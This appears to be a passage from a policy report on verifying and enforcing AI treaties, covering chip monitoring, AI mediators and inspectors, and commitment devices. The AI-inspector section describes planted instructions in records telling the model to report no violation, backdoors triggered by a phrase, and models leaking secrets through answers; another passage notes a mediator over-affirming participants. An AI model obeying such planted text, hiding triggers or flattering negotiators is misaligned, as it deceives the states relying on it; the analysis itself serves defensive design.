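In December 2025, Nvidia voluntarily took a step towards verification by announcing optional software for monitoring chips. The software could also estimate which country a chip was in from how quickly it replied. Customers decide whether to install it, so it is of little use against a determined smuggler.

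An AI treaty would need more precise location measurements than export control does. To distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one 50 km away, the verifier would need a landmark close to the declared site and a total delay of less than half a millisecond. Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip was computing.

### Usage reports and the guarantee processor

To report its usage, a chip has to count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for its calculations, memory use and traffic with other chips. But engineers built these counters to find faults, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware (its built-in software), so a dishonest owner might falsify the counts.

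Even an accurate count of operations would not show what the chips were used for. At the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second used earlier, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, about 30 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The total would be the same whether the chips had trained one large model, trained thousands of small ones or answered customers' questions.

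Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. As Ansari describes it, a sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. This guarantee processor would count operations, hash the training data and sign records of the work. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and might permanently disable the chip.

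If these records accounted for 98 per cent of a chip's capacity, at most 2 per cent would be left for hidden work. The verifier could also see which chips had worked together, so a large training run would no longer look like many small jobs.

Nobody has built a FlexHEG device or tested one against physical attacks. It is also unclear how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. They doubt that chips will ever check compliance fully automatically, partly because governments would see this as a violation of sovereignty.

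Petrie has also designed a version without an enclosure, with thousands of tiny metering circuits spread across the chip. These circuits could also stop a chip that lacked a valid licence. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks the circuits would have to be larger to protect against attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage.

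### What is ready

Ansari reviewed the research and sorted 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use, splitting some between categories. The table gives the main examples.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Available | Cloud companies' records, power meters, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by timed reply, chip registries, attestation with existing commercial features |
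| Needs research | Secure usage meters, FlexHEG, proof of how a model was trained, attestation that could withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, limits on communication built into chips |

None of the available mechanisms is a new chip feature. The features that would help a treaty most are mainly in the third row. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they may miss progress that a chip maker or an intelligence agency has kept secret.

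Ansari also argues that the chips do not have to be tamper-proof. A well-equipped state laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. So it may be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find later, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. If each chip has its own key, a state that extracted one could forge reports only in that chip's name, and a registry might reveal that the same chip seemed to be in two places. A weakness introduced during design or manufacturing would be far more serious because it would affect every chip.

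### The chips that already exist

A new feature protects only the chips that have it. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, the number doubles every year, and every chip made from today on has the feature.

| Years from launch | All chips | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 0 | 10 million |
| 1 | 20 million | 10 million (50%) | 10 million |
| 2 | 40 million | 30 million (75%) | 10 million |
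| 3 | 80 million | 70 million (88%) | 10 million |

After two years, three quarters of the chips have the feature, but all 10 million old chips without it remain unless they wear out or their owners scrap them. Those are enough for 500 secret clusters of 20,000 chips each. The new chips would be faster, so the old ones would matter less for matching the frontier than for crossing a fixed threshold.

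Delay makes this problem worse. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms. If development took two years and the number of chips kept doubling each year, there would be 40 million old chips at launch instead of 10 million. If growth slowed to 30 per cent a year, there would be fewer old chips at launch, but only 41 per cent of all chips would have the feature two years after launch.

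Features that firmware can add to existing chips avoid much of this problem. The H100 already has the keys and attestation that a location check needs, for example. For other features, governments would have to scrap the old chips or keep them in monitored buildings.

### Why equipment outside the chip may come first

Harack and colleagues favour adding devices elsewhere in the data centre, such as the network taps described earlier. They think developers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. New on-chip mechanisms would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, and might require cooperation from both Nvidia and Huawei.

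External devices are also easier for rivals to trust. An AI chip needs the most advanced manufacturing to be competitive, and its maker guards the design closely. A device that only hashes network traffic can be much simpler. Two states could make it together in an older factory, or test it to confirm that it did nothing else. It could monitor old chips as well as new ones.

These advantages are partly theoretical. Harack and colleagues note that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of installing such devices at scale. They suggest using confidential computing and external devices in parallel. A state that wanted to cheat would then have to defeat two systems that depended on different manufacturers.

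### From export control to a treaty

The strongest political support for chip features comes from people who want to stop smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to make diverted chips easier to detect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the act becoming law. The mechanism could be a timed location check or a periodic inspection. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic inspections give smugglers time to move the chips unless inspectors arrive without warning.

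The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could of course meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment.

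By early December the act had not become law, but Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Chinese officials have treated such proposals as a threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches.

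Nvidia would find this hard to prove. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China could destroy a few chips to inspect them, since a function built into the design would be in every chip. But its engineers would have to recognise that function among tens of billions of transistors.

A feature built for export control could supply parts of a treaty system, because the keys, the timing method and the landmark software would work equally well for both. A law would also pay for testing them on a large scale. But the arrangements around them would have to change. The committee's text covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so China would learn nothing about chips in American data centres. CSET recommends that an organisation certified by the US government run the servers, and China would be unlikely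 to accept such an organisation as neutral.

Under a treaty between the United States and China, the same rules would have to apply to chips in both countries, and both governments would need to inspect the software and share control of the servers. The chips might report only whether they were at a declared site, so that neither side revealed the locations of its military computing to the other. Chinese manufacturers would have to build equivalent features into their own chips, and the United States would then have to ask whether it could trust those chips, as China now asks about Nvidia's.

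## Can AI systems help states negotiate and inspect?

Meters and chips can show how much computing a state does, and sometimes which model it runs, but answering some questions about compliance requires reading documents or messages. For example, a research team's messages may show that it is trying to automate AI research even if its electricity use does not. States also have to agree on terms before compliance can be checked. Researchers have proposed using AI systems to find terms that both sides prefer to no deal, mediate between negotiators, and inspect one side's secrets on the other's behalf.

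Inspection requires the most trust, because a government can read and reject a proposed treaty regardless of who drafted it, but it cannot check an inspector's verdict without seeing the secret information it is based on.

### Finding a trade that neither side would offer

Suppose State A wants a low limit on the size of training runs, and State B wants to buy more of A's advanced chips. Each state divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about each.

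| | Training limit | Chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| **State A** | 80 | 20 |
| **State B** | 20 | 80 |

If they meet halfway on both issues, each state gets 50 points. If B accepts the low limit and A sells the chips, each gets 80. But neither wants to be the first to admit which issue it cares less about. If A says it doesn't much mind selling chips, B may take the sales for granted and also demand a higher limit. An intermediary with access to both states' priorities can propose the trade, so neither state has to offer it.

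AI could help most in negotiations with many issues. An agreement with ten open issues and three options for each has 59,049 possible packages. Negotiators can discuss only a few of them, while an AI system could score them all.

However, B can guess from the proposal itself that A cares more about the limit. *LLMs as trusted mediators*, an online proposal for agreements between AI companies, warns that failed talks may be worse than no talks if they leak each side's position. Under its scheme, each company would send an encrypted account of its progress to a language model running on hardware that can attest to which code it is running.

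Even if nothing leaks, the states may lie to the mediator. The mediator might use the priorities they report to find the package that gives both sides the highest equal score.

| Reported priorities | A's real score | B's real score |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 80 | 80 |
| A claims to value the issues equally, and B is honest | 85 | 62 |
| Both claim to value the issues equally | 50 | 50 |

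When only A lies, it appears to gain just 50 points from the low limit, so the mediator also lets it hold back about a quarter of the chips. When both lie, the mediator finds nothing to trade and splits each issue evenly. Economists have proved that in many kinds of bargaining, no procedure can both find every worthwhile deal and make honesty the best strategy for each side. A mediator could check some claims against government records, but then both states would have to trust it as an inspector too.

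### What the experiments have tested

The best-known early result comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then held a simulated election and showed the group the winning statement. Participants criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

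Participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after the AI-mediated discussions, but not after discussions without a mediator. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that the system counts rankings because participants could gain influence by exaggerating if it added up how strongly they felt. They also report that the revised statements tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. In talks among many states, that could reward whichever government objected most.

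This setting differs greatly from arms control, because the participants had little reason to lie and the statements did not commit them to anything. A statement can also win support by being vague, while a treaty has to be precise enough for two suspicious governments to agree later on what counts as a breach. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a related criticism, that a system designed to maximise consensus may undermine real deliberation. People also may not want such help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, though they did not see what the AI could produce.

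An experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) comes closer to bargaining. The researchers recruited 164 people to play an online seller in a dispute with a customer, always played by an AI system, who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had posted about each other. Some pairs had no mediator, some had an untrained human, and some had OpenAI's GPT-5. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities.

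The customer valued a refund at 57 points out of 100 and keeping their bad review up at 14. The average seller valued avoiding a refund at 39 and removing the review at 30. Trading a refund for the review's removal would therefore have served both sides fairly well. The AI suggested such trades significantly more often than the human mediators did, and it was better at reducing negative emotion. It may also have led to better deals, but that effect was only marginally significant.

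Hale and Gratch also asked participants to restate their priorities afterwards. The two sets of answers correlated at only 0.58, so even an honest party may give a mediator an unreliable account of what it wants. Governments' accounts may be less reliable than individuals' because their ministries disagree, as American agencies did over chemical weapons inspections in 1984.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared AI with professional mediators in the preparatory interviews that come before a negotiation. Participants trusted the two about equally and were about as confident of reaching a good agreement with either. The AI's estimates of what people wanted had 36 per cent less error than the mediators' estimates. At first the AI affirmed what people told it too readily, but new instructions cut the rate from 36.6 to 16.8 per cent, about the human level.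 In talks between states, a mediator that flatters both governments could leave each convinced that its demands are reasonable. The study covered only preparation, relied mostly on participants' own reports, and did not measure whether they kept the agreements they made.

AI systems can also negotiate for one side. In *PieArena* (2026), students on a negotiation course bargained with AI agents and reached a deal in about 92 per cent of 89 sessions and about 93 per cent of another 55. These high rates are encouraging, but a negotiator can also reach agreement by giving too much away. *ProMediate* (2025) tests AI mediators in talks among several parties, all played by a language model. The parties are accommodating in the easy version and competitive in the hard one. Researchers can repeat such talks cheaply, but a model imitating a stubborn negotiator may give way to arguments that would not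 persuade a real one.

In all these experiments, participants had little to lose from a bad outcome. The first diplomatic use is therefore more likely to be private, with each government testing possible offers on its own computers before a meeting. This does not require rivals to trust each other, but neither system would have access to both sides' real priorities, so the rivals could miss the trade in the example.

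### An inspector that forgets

An AI inspector would read records that a state could never show to a rival's officials. The procedure would run roughly as follows.

1. Both states sign a plan that specifies the records, the model, its exact instructions and the answers it may give.
2. A sealed computer attests that it is running this plan and nothing else.
3. The inspected state sends its records, encrypted so that only that computer can read them.
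4. The model reads the records and answers the agreed question. A simple program blocks any output except "yes" or "no".
5. The computer erases the records and everything the model wrote while reading them.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) explains why a language model might be better than cryptography at answering questions about private data without revealing the data. Cryptography already lets two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their wealth, because the question is a comparison of two numbers. Nobody can write "Was this team trying to automate AI research?" as a formula, but a model can assess that from the team's documents. The guarantee is weaker, however, because cryptographic protocols come with mathematical proofs, while confidence in a model rests largely on testing.

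Working prototypes exist. *Auditor in a box* describes one that runs an open model on rented confidential-computing hardware. A related paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, applies the idea to AI companies that monitor their customers' conversations for dangerous uses. A customer could confirm that the company was looking only for the agreed dangers, because any change to the monitoring plan would need both parties' signatures.

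For two rival states, nearly every part of the system is a possible point of failure.

| What both sides must trust | How it could fail | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It overlooks certain violations, or signals secrets through its answers | Several models from different countries, and a majority vote |
| The instructions | They miss a kind of violation, or ask for more than the states agreed | Joint tests on invented records |
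| The records | The inspected state leaves out or alters documents | Earlier cryptographic commitments, and visits to check the source |
| The hardware | It contains a back door or leaks data | The jointly secured data centre described earlier |
| The erasure | Some of the data survive | Memory that loses its contents when the power is off |

The inspected state can try to manipulate the model through the records it hands over. It might hide a sentence in an old email telling the model to report that nothing is wrong, or write documents in a way it knows the model will misread. If the model is open, both sides can study it before they agree to use it, but the inspected state can also test tricks on its own copy until one works. Keeping the model secret would make this testing harder, but the inspected state would then have to trust a model it could not examine. IFP expects a constant "cat-and-mouse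 game" and would not rely on AI inspectors alone.

Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. IFP warns, in a discussion of military systems, that a model can behave normally until something triggers it to act against its users. An adversary can cause this by tampering with the training data, but it can also arise by accident. A state that influenced the model's training might therefore teach it to ignore violations in any file containing a particular phrase. Examining the model might not reveal this, because neither side can read a large model as it could a short program. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model for back doors, so they do not solve this problem.

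The verifier could also plant hidden behaviour in the model to spy on the company being inspected. A reader's comment on *Auditor in a box* gives the example of a model that raises a false alarm whenever it detects that the company is using a certain training technique. The company could prove its innocence on appeal, but its rival would already have learned that it uses the technique. A single inspection with a yes-or-no answer reveals little, at most one bit of information. But 20 such answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so an agreement would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

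The same comment suggests using five models from five countries and releasing only the majority's answer. If each model independently had a 10 per cent chance of being under a spy's control, the chance of three or more being controlled would be less than 1 per cent. The real risk would be higher because developers train their models on similar data, so the same trick might fool several models.

Longer answers are riskier. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system that answers open questions about private documents. They found that secure hardware alone was not enough, because the model could still repeat secrets in its answers. They retrained the model to resist this and added a second check that rewrites suspicious answers. In their tests, very little then leaked, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six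 percentage points. When the system searches a database, it reads every record, so an observer cannot tell which ones mattered. But, like other confidential computing, the design requires trust in the chip maker, and it does not address attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

Erasure can be harder than it looks, because although a model does not change its weights by reading, the computer running it may keep copies of what it read. In early 2025 Shumailov and colleagues noted that leading AI chips had no built-in way to guarantee that no data remained, so operators would have to cut the power between jobs. They also imagined a purpose-built machine in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, which inspectors could X-ray to compare the images with its blueprints.

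To handle false accusations, *Auditor in a box* would let the accused party appeal by submitting further evidence, which the model would read under the same secrecy. A public log would record every appeal, so others could see if a party kept making small changes until it passed. But an appeal cannot help with missing records. If a state never gives the inspector the files of a secret project, the inspector may truthfully report that the files it read show no violation. People would still have to visit and check that the system was connected to the real records.

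States may also be reluctant to hand inspections to a neutral machine. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counted 61 verification mechanisms in past agreements between two parties, 58 of which relied on the parties inspecting each other. States would probably accept AI inspectors more easily as a supplement to national inspectors, checking the documents that those inspectors could not see.

### Would these tools arrive anyway?

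Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for developing such applications early. Companies will eventually build most of the useful ones, but markets take time and leave gaps. A deliberate effort might bring forward the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, and the less profitable ones by many months or years. When AI is advancing quickly, a few months could determine whether a tool for checking a treaty arrives before the capability the treaty is meant to limit. Developers can also start without anyone's permission, whereas slowing dangerous AI usually requires agreement.

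Forethought suggests collecting specialised training data, writing tests of how well AI systems negotiate, and persuading those who control large amounts of compute to use some of it for these tools. In 2025 it thought that around 30 per cent of people working on threats to humanity's survival should already be focusing on beneficial AI applications. It also acknowledged that better coordination could help small groups seize power or extort others.

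One objection to investing in these tools now is that general AI progress will deliver them anyway. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) notes that early investment may only replace work that companies would have done, and that later AI may reproduce it with little effort. New methods can also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software. Forethought therefore recommends choosing applications that the market neglects and building things that will outlast current models, such as good datasets.

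The reply is fairly strong for negotiation and mediation. The Habermas Machine needed models trained on participants' ratings, but two years later Hale and Gratch used a commercial model with about a page of instructions. Businesses have their own reasons to pay for better negotiating software, and governments can adapt it. Special effort would be more useful for realistic tests, such as mock treaty talks in which experienced diplomats try to deceive the mediator.

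The reply is weaker for AI inspectors. A more capable model will understand documents better and may be harder to trick, but two hostile governments would still need a computer they both trust and a reason to believe that the model has no hidden loyalties. A more capable model that did have them might even find subtler ways to pass on what it had read. Demand for commercial audits will fund some of the work, but not protection against a hostile government.

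## Can technical devices bind states to AI restraint?

An inspector, human or AI, may be able to tell whether a state is complying with an agreement now, but not whether it will still comply next year. A government may keep a promise only until it is strong enough to break it. Commitment devices, which make a promise harder to break or increase the penalty for breaking it, are meant to solve this problem.

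### The commitment problem

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why people may want to limit their own freedom. He pointed out that companies have a "right" to be sued, which helps them because few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court. Without some way of being held to a promise, even a sincere person may be unable to make a deal. For example, a kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would gladly promise to stay silent, but the prisoner cannot make that promise believable.

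States often cannot trust each other's promises because no court above them can force them to keep their word. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing cheats the next time they meet, but this fails if the first betrayal is fatal.

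Fearon also shows how a shift in power can cause a war even if neither side has secrets. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values a payoff next year at 90 per cent of the same payoff this year, so the whole future is worth 10. State A would have an even chance of winning a war today, but progress in AI will raise its chance to 80 per cent next year. War would reduce State B's payoff by 1.

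| State B's option | Value to B |
|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| Take everything this year, then whatever A offers once it is stronger | 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 − 1) = 1.9 |
| Split everything evenly for ever, if A could bind itself to this | 5 |

B fights, although both states would do better with the even split. A cannot credibly promise that split, because next year it could demand more and B would have to accept. Verification would not help, since B already knows everything about A. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism underlies the different commitment problems that Fearon describes. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

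One remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. The devices below are meant to do something similar with chips, models and money.

### Chips that need permission to run

The most direct device is a chip that stops working unless other parties keep approving it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work like temporary passwords, each unlocking a set amount of computing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) explains how a chip would check these licences.

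1. One or more regulators sign a licence that names a particular chip and its allowance. Under a treaty, the regulators could be the governments of rival states.
2. The chip checks the signatures and confirms that the licence carries its own identity number.
3. It runs until it has used up the allowance.
4. It then looks in its memory for another valid licence. If it finds none, it stops or slows down. In one design that Ansari describes, it falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

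A government that suspected a breach could stop signing new licences. Licences would also help with chips that a state claims to have lost. If a state reported 50,000 chips missing but had actually moved them to a secret site, the chips would soon be of little use without new licences.

A licence must cover only a short period to be effective. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s would take only 2.9 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit on training runs in MIRI's draft agreement. If each licence covered 30 days of computing, a state could perform ten times that many operations after its rival stopped signing licences. The 2024 design would also let chips store several licences to avoid interruptions, which would give a state leaving the agreement even more computing time.

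Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest locking in rules as well. The chips they propose would contain the guarantee processor described earlier and would, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety checks. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and every major power would have to sign the next one.

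They also describe several ways a state could get around the lock. A state with its own chip factories could make new chips without it, though this would take time and give its rivals some warning. A state could also find a flaw that unlocked its existing chips, or extract a powerful model through a single compromised device and run it elsewhere.

A flaw in the lock would be especially dangerous because the state that found it could break the rules while its rival's chips still enforced them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one that the chips enforced. With verification alone, a state that detects cheating can immediately put its own chips to the forbidden use. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of cheating could be decisive, because no government could respond in time.

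Nobody has built a joint approval system, and Ansari notes that designers have not yet decided what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

### Two keys out of three

Suppose the United States, China and a third bloc share control of the licences, and any two of them can issue one. Cryptographers can divide a secret key so that any two shares reveal it but one alone does not. If the key is 7, the shares could be points on a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step.

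| Holder | Step | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 10 |
| China | 2 | 13 |
| Third bloc | 3 | 16 |

The United States and China can see that the line rises by 3 between their two points, and trace it back to 7. China alone knows only that the line passes through 13 at step 2, which is true of lines with many different starting points. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one share gives no clue at all.)

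But once two blocs have reconstructed the key, either could keep it and issue licences alone. A safer design gives each bloc its own key and has the chip check for two separate signatures.

The number of signatures matters more than the cryptography. In the table, each bloc has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing to sign in a given month.

| Signatures needed | Can a bloc license its own chips alone? | Chance that all chips stop that month | Who can shut another bloc's chips down? |
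|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Yes | 0.1% | Nobody |
| 2 of 3 | No | 2.8% | Any two blocs together |
| 3 of 3 | No | 27% | Any one bloc |

If a chip license needs a signature from only one of the three blocs, it binds nobody, because each bloc can sign for itself. If all three must sign, any bloc can demand concessions by withholding its signature. Requiring two signatures avoids both problems, but two blocs could leave the agreement together, license each other's chips and disable the third's. China would have little reason to accept this if the other two blocs were the United States and its allies.

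Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto over new rules. They suggest that changing the rules should require every signature, while extending the existing rules should require only a majority. A dispute would then be less likely to shut down the world's AI chips. With three blocs, however, any two form a majority and could threaten the third. A group large enough to extend the old rules could also sign stricter new ones in public, then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

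### Hostages and deposits

Rulers once exchanged hostages to guarantee their promises. States could similarly put AI data centres where the other side controls the power switch, such as on the other side's territory or in a neutral country. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that once chips are concentrated in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. A state that kept 80 per cent of its chips at sites the other side could switch off would lose them if it left the agreement, so a large training run would take it five times as long.

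The owner could reduce this loss by copying its models home first. A one-terabyte model would take less than 14 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit link, so each site would also need a gateway like those described earlier. The host could also abuse its position by seizing the chips or threatening to cut the power in an unrelated dispute. States would therefore be reluctant to put military or essential civilian computing at these sites.

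A state could instead deposit money that it would lose if it broke the agreement. Schelling gives the example of a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller then knows the buyer cannot afford to offer more. But the seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all off would cost too much. By the same logic, several neutral countries should hold a state's deposit.

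The main difficulty is the size of the deposit. If a state would gain *G* by cheating and would lose its deposit with probability *p* if it cheated, the deposit must be at least *G*/*p*. A company that could gain $1 billion by cheating, with an even chance of being caught, would have to deposit $2 billion. At the same odds, a state that valued a decisive lead in AI at $5 trillion would have to deposit $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year.

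Even losing a very large sum may not change a government's mind. Western countries froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia continued the war. This is an imperfect test, because Russia had not agreed to the penalty in advance and may not have expected it.

Chips make better collateral than money, because a state that forfeits them also loses some of its ability to race. Another option is to withhold future chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a country could buy large numbers of advanced chips only if inspectors found that the country was compliant. This would give importers a continuing reason to comply, but would do less to restrain a state that made its own chips or had already bought enough. Scher and Thiergart similarly think shared export controls would be difficult to make robust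 against a member that later broke the agreement.

### Releasing secrets after a breach

A state could also deposit its best model or training methods in encrypted form and agree that the other parties would receive the key if a jointly run system recorded that the state had broken the rules. Cheating would then bring a smaller advantage, because rivals would immediately catch up to the level of the deposit.

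The secrets would have to be recent. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the estimate cited earlier, a rival that received year-old methods would need three times as much compute to match the cheat. The depositor could also hand over false or incomplete files, so inspectors would have to check them against earlier cryptographic commitments. A false alarm would do permanent damage, since nobody can take back a released secret. Aarne and Petrie consider a related rule, under which chips would not run a new model until its owner had shared it, and conclude that this would be technically difficult without a trusted third party.

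### Moving in small steps

States can also reduce the need for trust by dividing a large promise into small ones. Schelling imagines two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but neither wants to give first. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to continue because the other will stop if they don't.

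Two states could shut down their largest data centres by taking turns giving up small batches of chips. If each had 100,000 chips to give up and each batch was 5,000, a state that kept to the agreement would never be more than 5,000 chips behind. They would not need a court or special chips, but they would have to be able to count each other's batches.

Disarming in small steps works only if no single step is decisive. In Fearon's example, gunslingers cannot disarm gradually if the last bullet is as deadly as the first. The incentive to comply also weakens near the end, when a state that cheats has little future cooperation to lose. Gradual steps suit shutting down chips better than handing over a dangerous model, because a state that receives the model gets everything it needs at once.

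### Programs that read each other

In theory, a promise can be made conditional on the other side's promise. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines that each player in a game submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, race.*

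With the payoffs from the first section, State A submits this program and State B considers three options.

| State B's program | What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Always race | Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Always restrain | A races, B restrains | 4 | 0 |

A and B each do best by submitting the same program. Both then show restraint, even though they play only once and have no court to enforce it. B cannot gain by cheating because any change to its program also changes what A does.

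Mutual racing is still possible. If A submits "always race", B can do no better than race too. Tennenholtz also proves that suitable programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff it could guarantee itself, which is 1 in this game. Some of these outcomes are unfair. For example, B might always restrain while A races half the time, giving A an average payoff of 3.5 and B 1.5. The states would still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

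The simple program is also fragile, since one extra space in the text would make both sides race. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a less fragile one. It restrains outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. The small probability keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever. At 1 per cent, the chain of simulations would end after about 100 rounds on average.

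*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result for conditional commitments in general. "I will restrain if you will" can become circular when both sides say it, but the paper's model avoids this. It shows that two players with simple commitment devices can achieve any possible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. Players can reach the same payoffs by meeting repeatedly, so conditional commitments could in principle help in the gunslingers' case, where repetition fails. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the idea to players with secrets, who reveal them only if the other side makes suitable commitments.

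States do not fit the assumptions of these theorems. A government has no complete text that a rival can read, its leaders can change their minds after showing their plans, and it can act outside the shared computer. Tennenholtz's proof assumes that each player carries out whatever its program selects, which a sovereign state cannot guarantee.

AI chips come closer to binding states because both sides could read the rules in a chip's firmware, and the chip would follow them without a further decision by the government. But a state with enough chips that lack such rules can submit a cooperative program and race anyway.

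### Detection, response and breakout

Since a determined state can probably escape any of these devices eventually, the practical question is whether it can do so fast enough to benefit. A device succeeds if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Response time includes the weeks governments spend arguing about the evidence and the time their countermeasures take to work. If the rival's own chips are locked, it also includes the time needed to unlock them.

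Suppose a state would gain a decisive advantage by training a model that requires 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its rival needs 60 days to detect a breach and another 90 to respond, 150 in total. Joint licences have disabled all the state's declared chips, but it has 20,000 hidden H100s. The table shows how long the training run would take.

| Situation | Usable chips | Operations still needed | Breakout time | Does the device succeed? |
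|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hidden chips | 20,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 434 days | Yes |
| Another 100,000 chips in secret storage | 120,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 72 days | No |
| A copied model with 90% of its training done | 20,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 43 days | No |
| One year of threefold progress in algorithms | 20,000 | 10²⁶ | 145 days | No, narrowly |

Stored chips are a realistic concern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch identified the facilities housing 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. The 100,000 stored chips in the example would be only 0.5 per cent of the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous AI comes to require less compute,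 the search for hidden chips will be the first part of an enforcement system to fail.

The copied model is worse, because it fits on a few hard drives and contains the result of months of computation in a large data centre. Limits on chips therefore need to come with strict control of models already close to the danger level.

How long a lead has to be before it tempts a government depends on what it expects to gain. Aarne and Petrie's model sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1. If winning the race is worth *w*, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *c*, and the state that defects first wins with probability *q*, the agreement is stable when

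*w* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1

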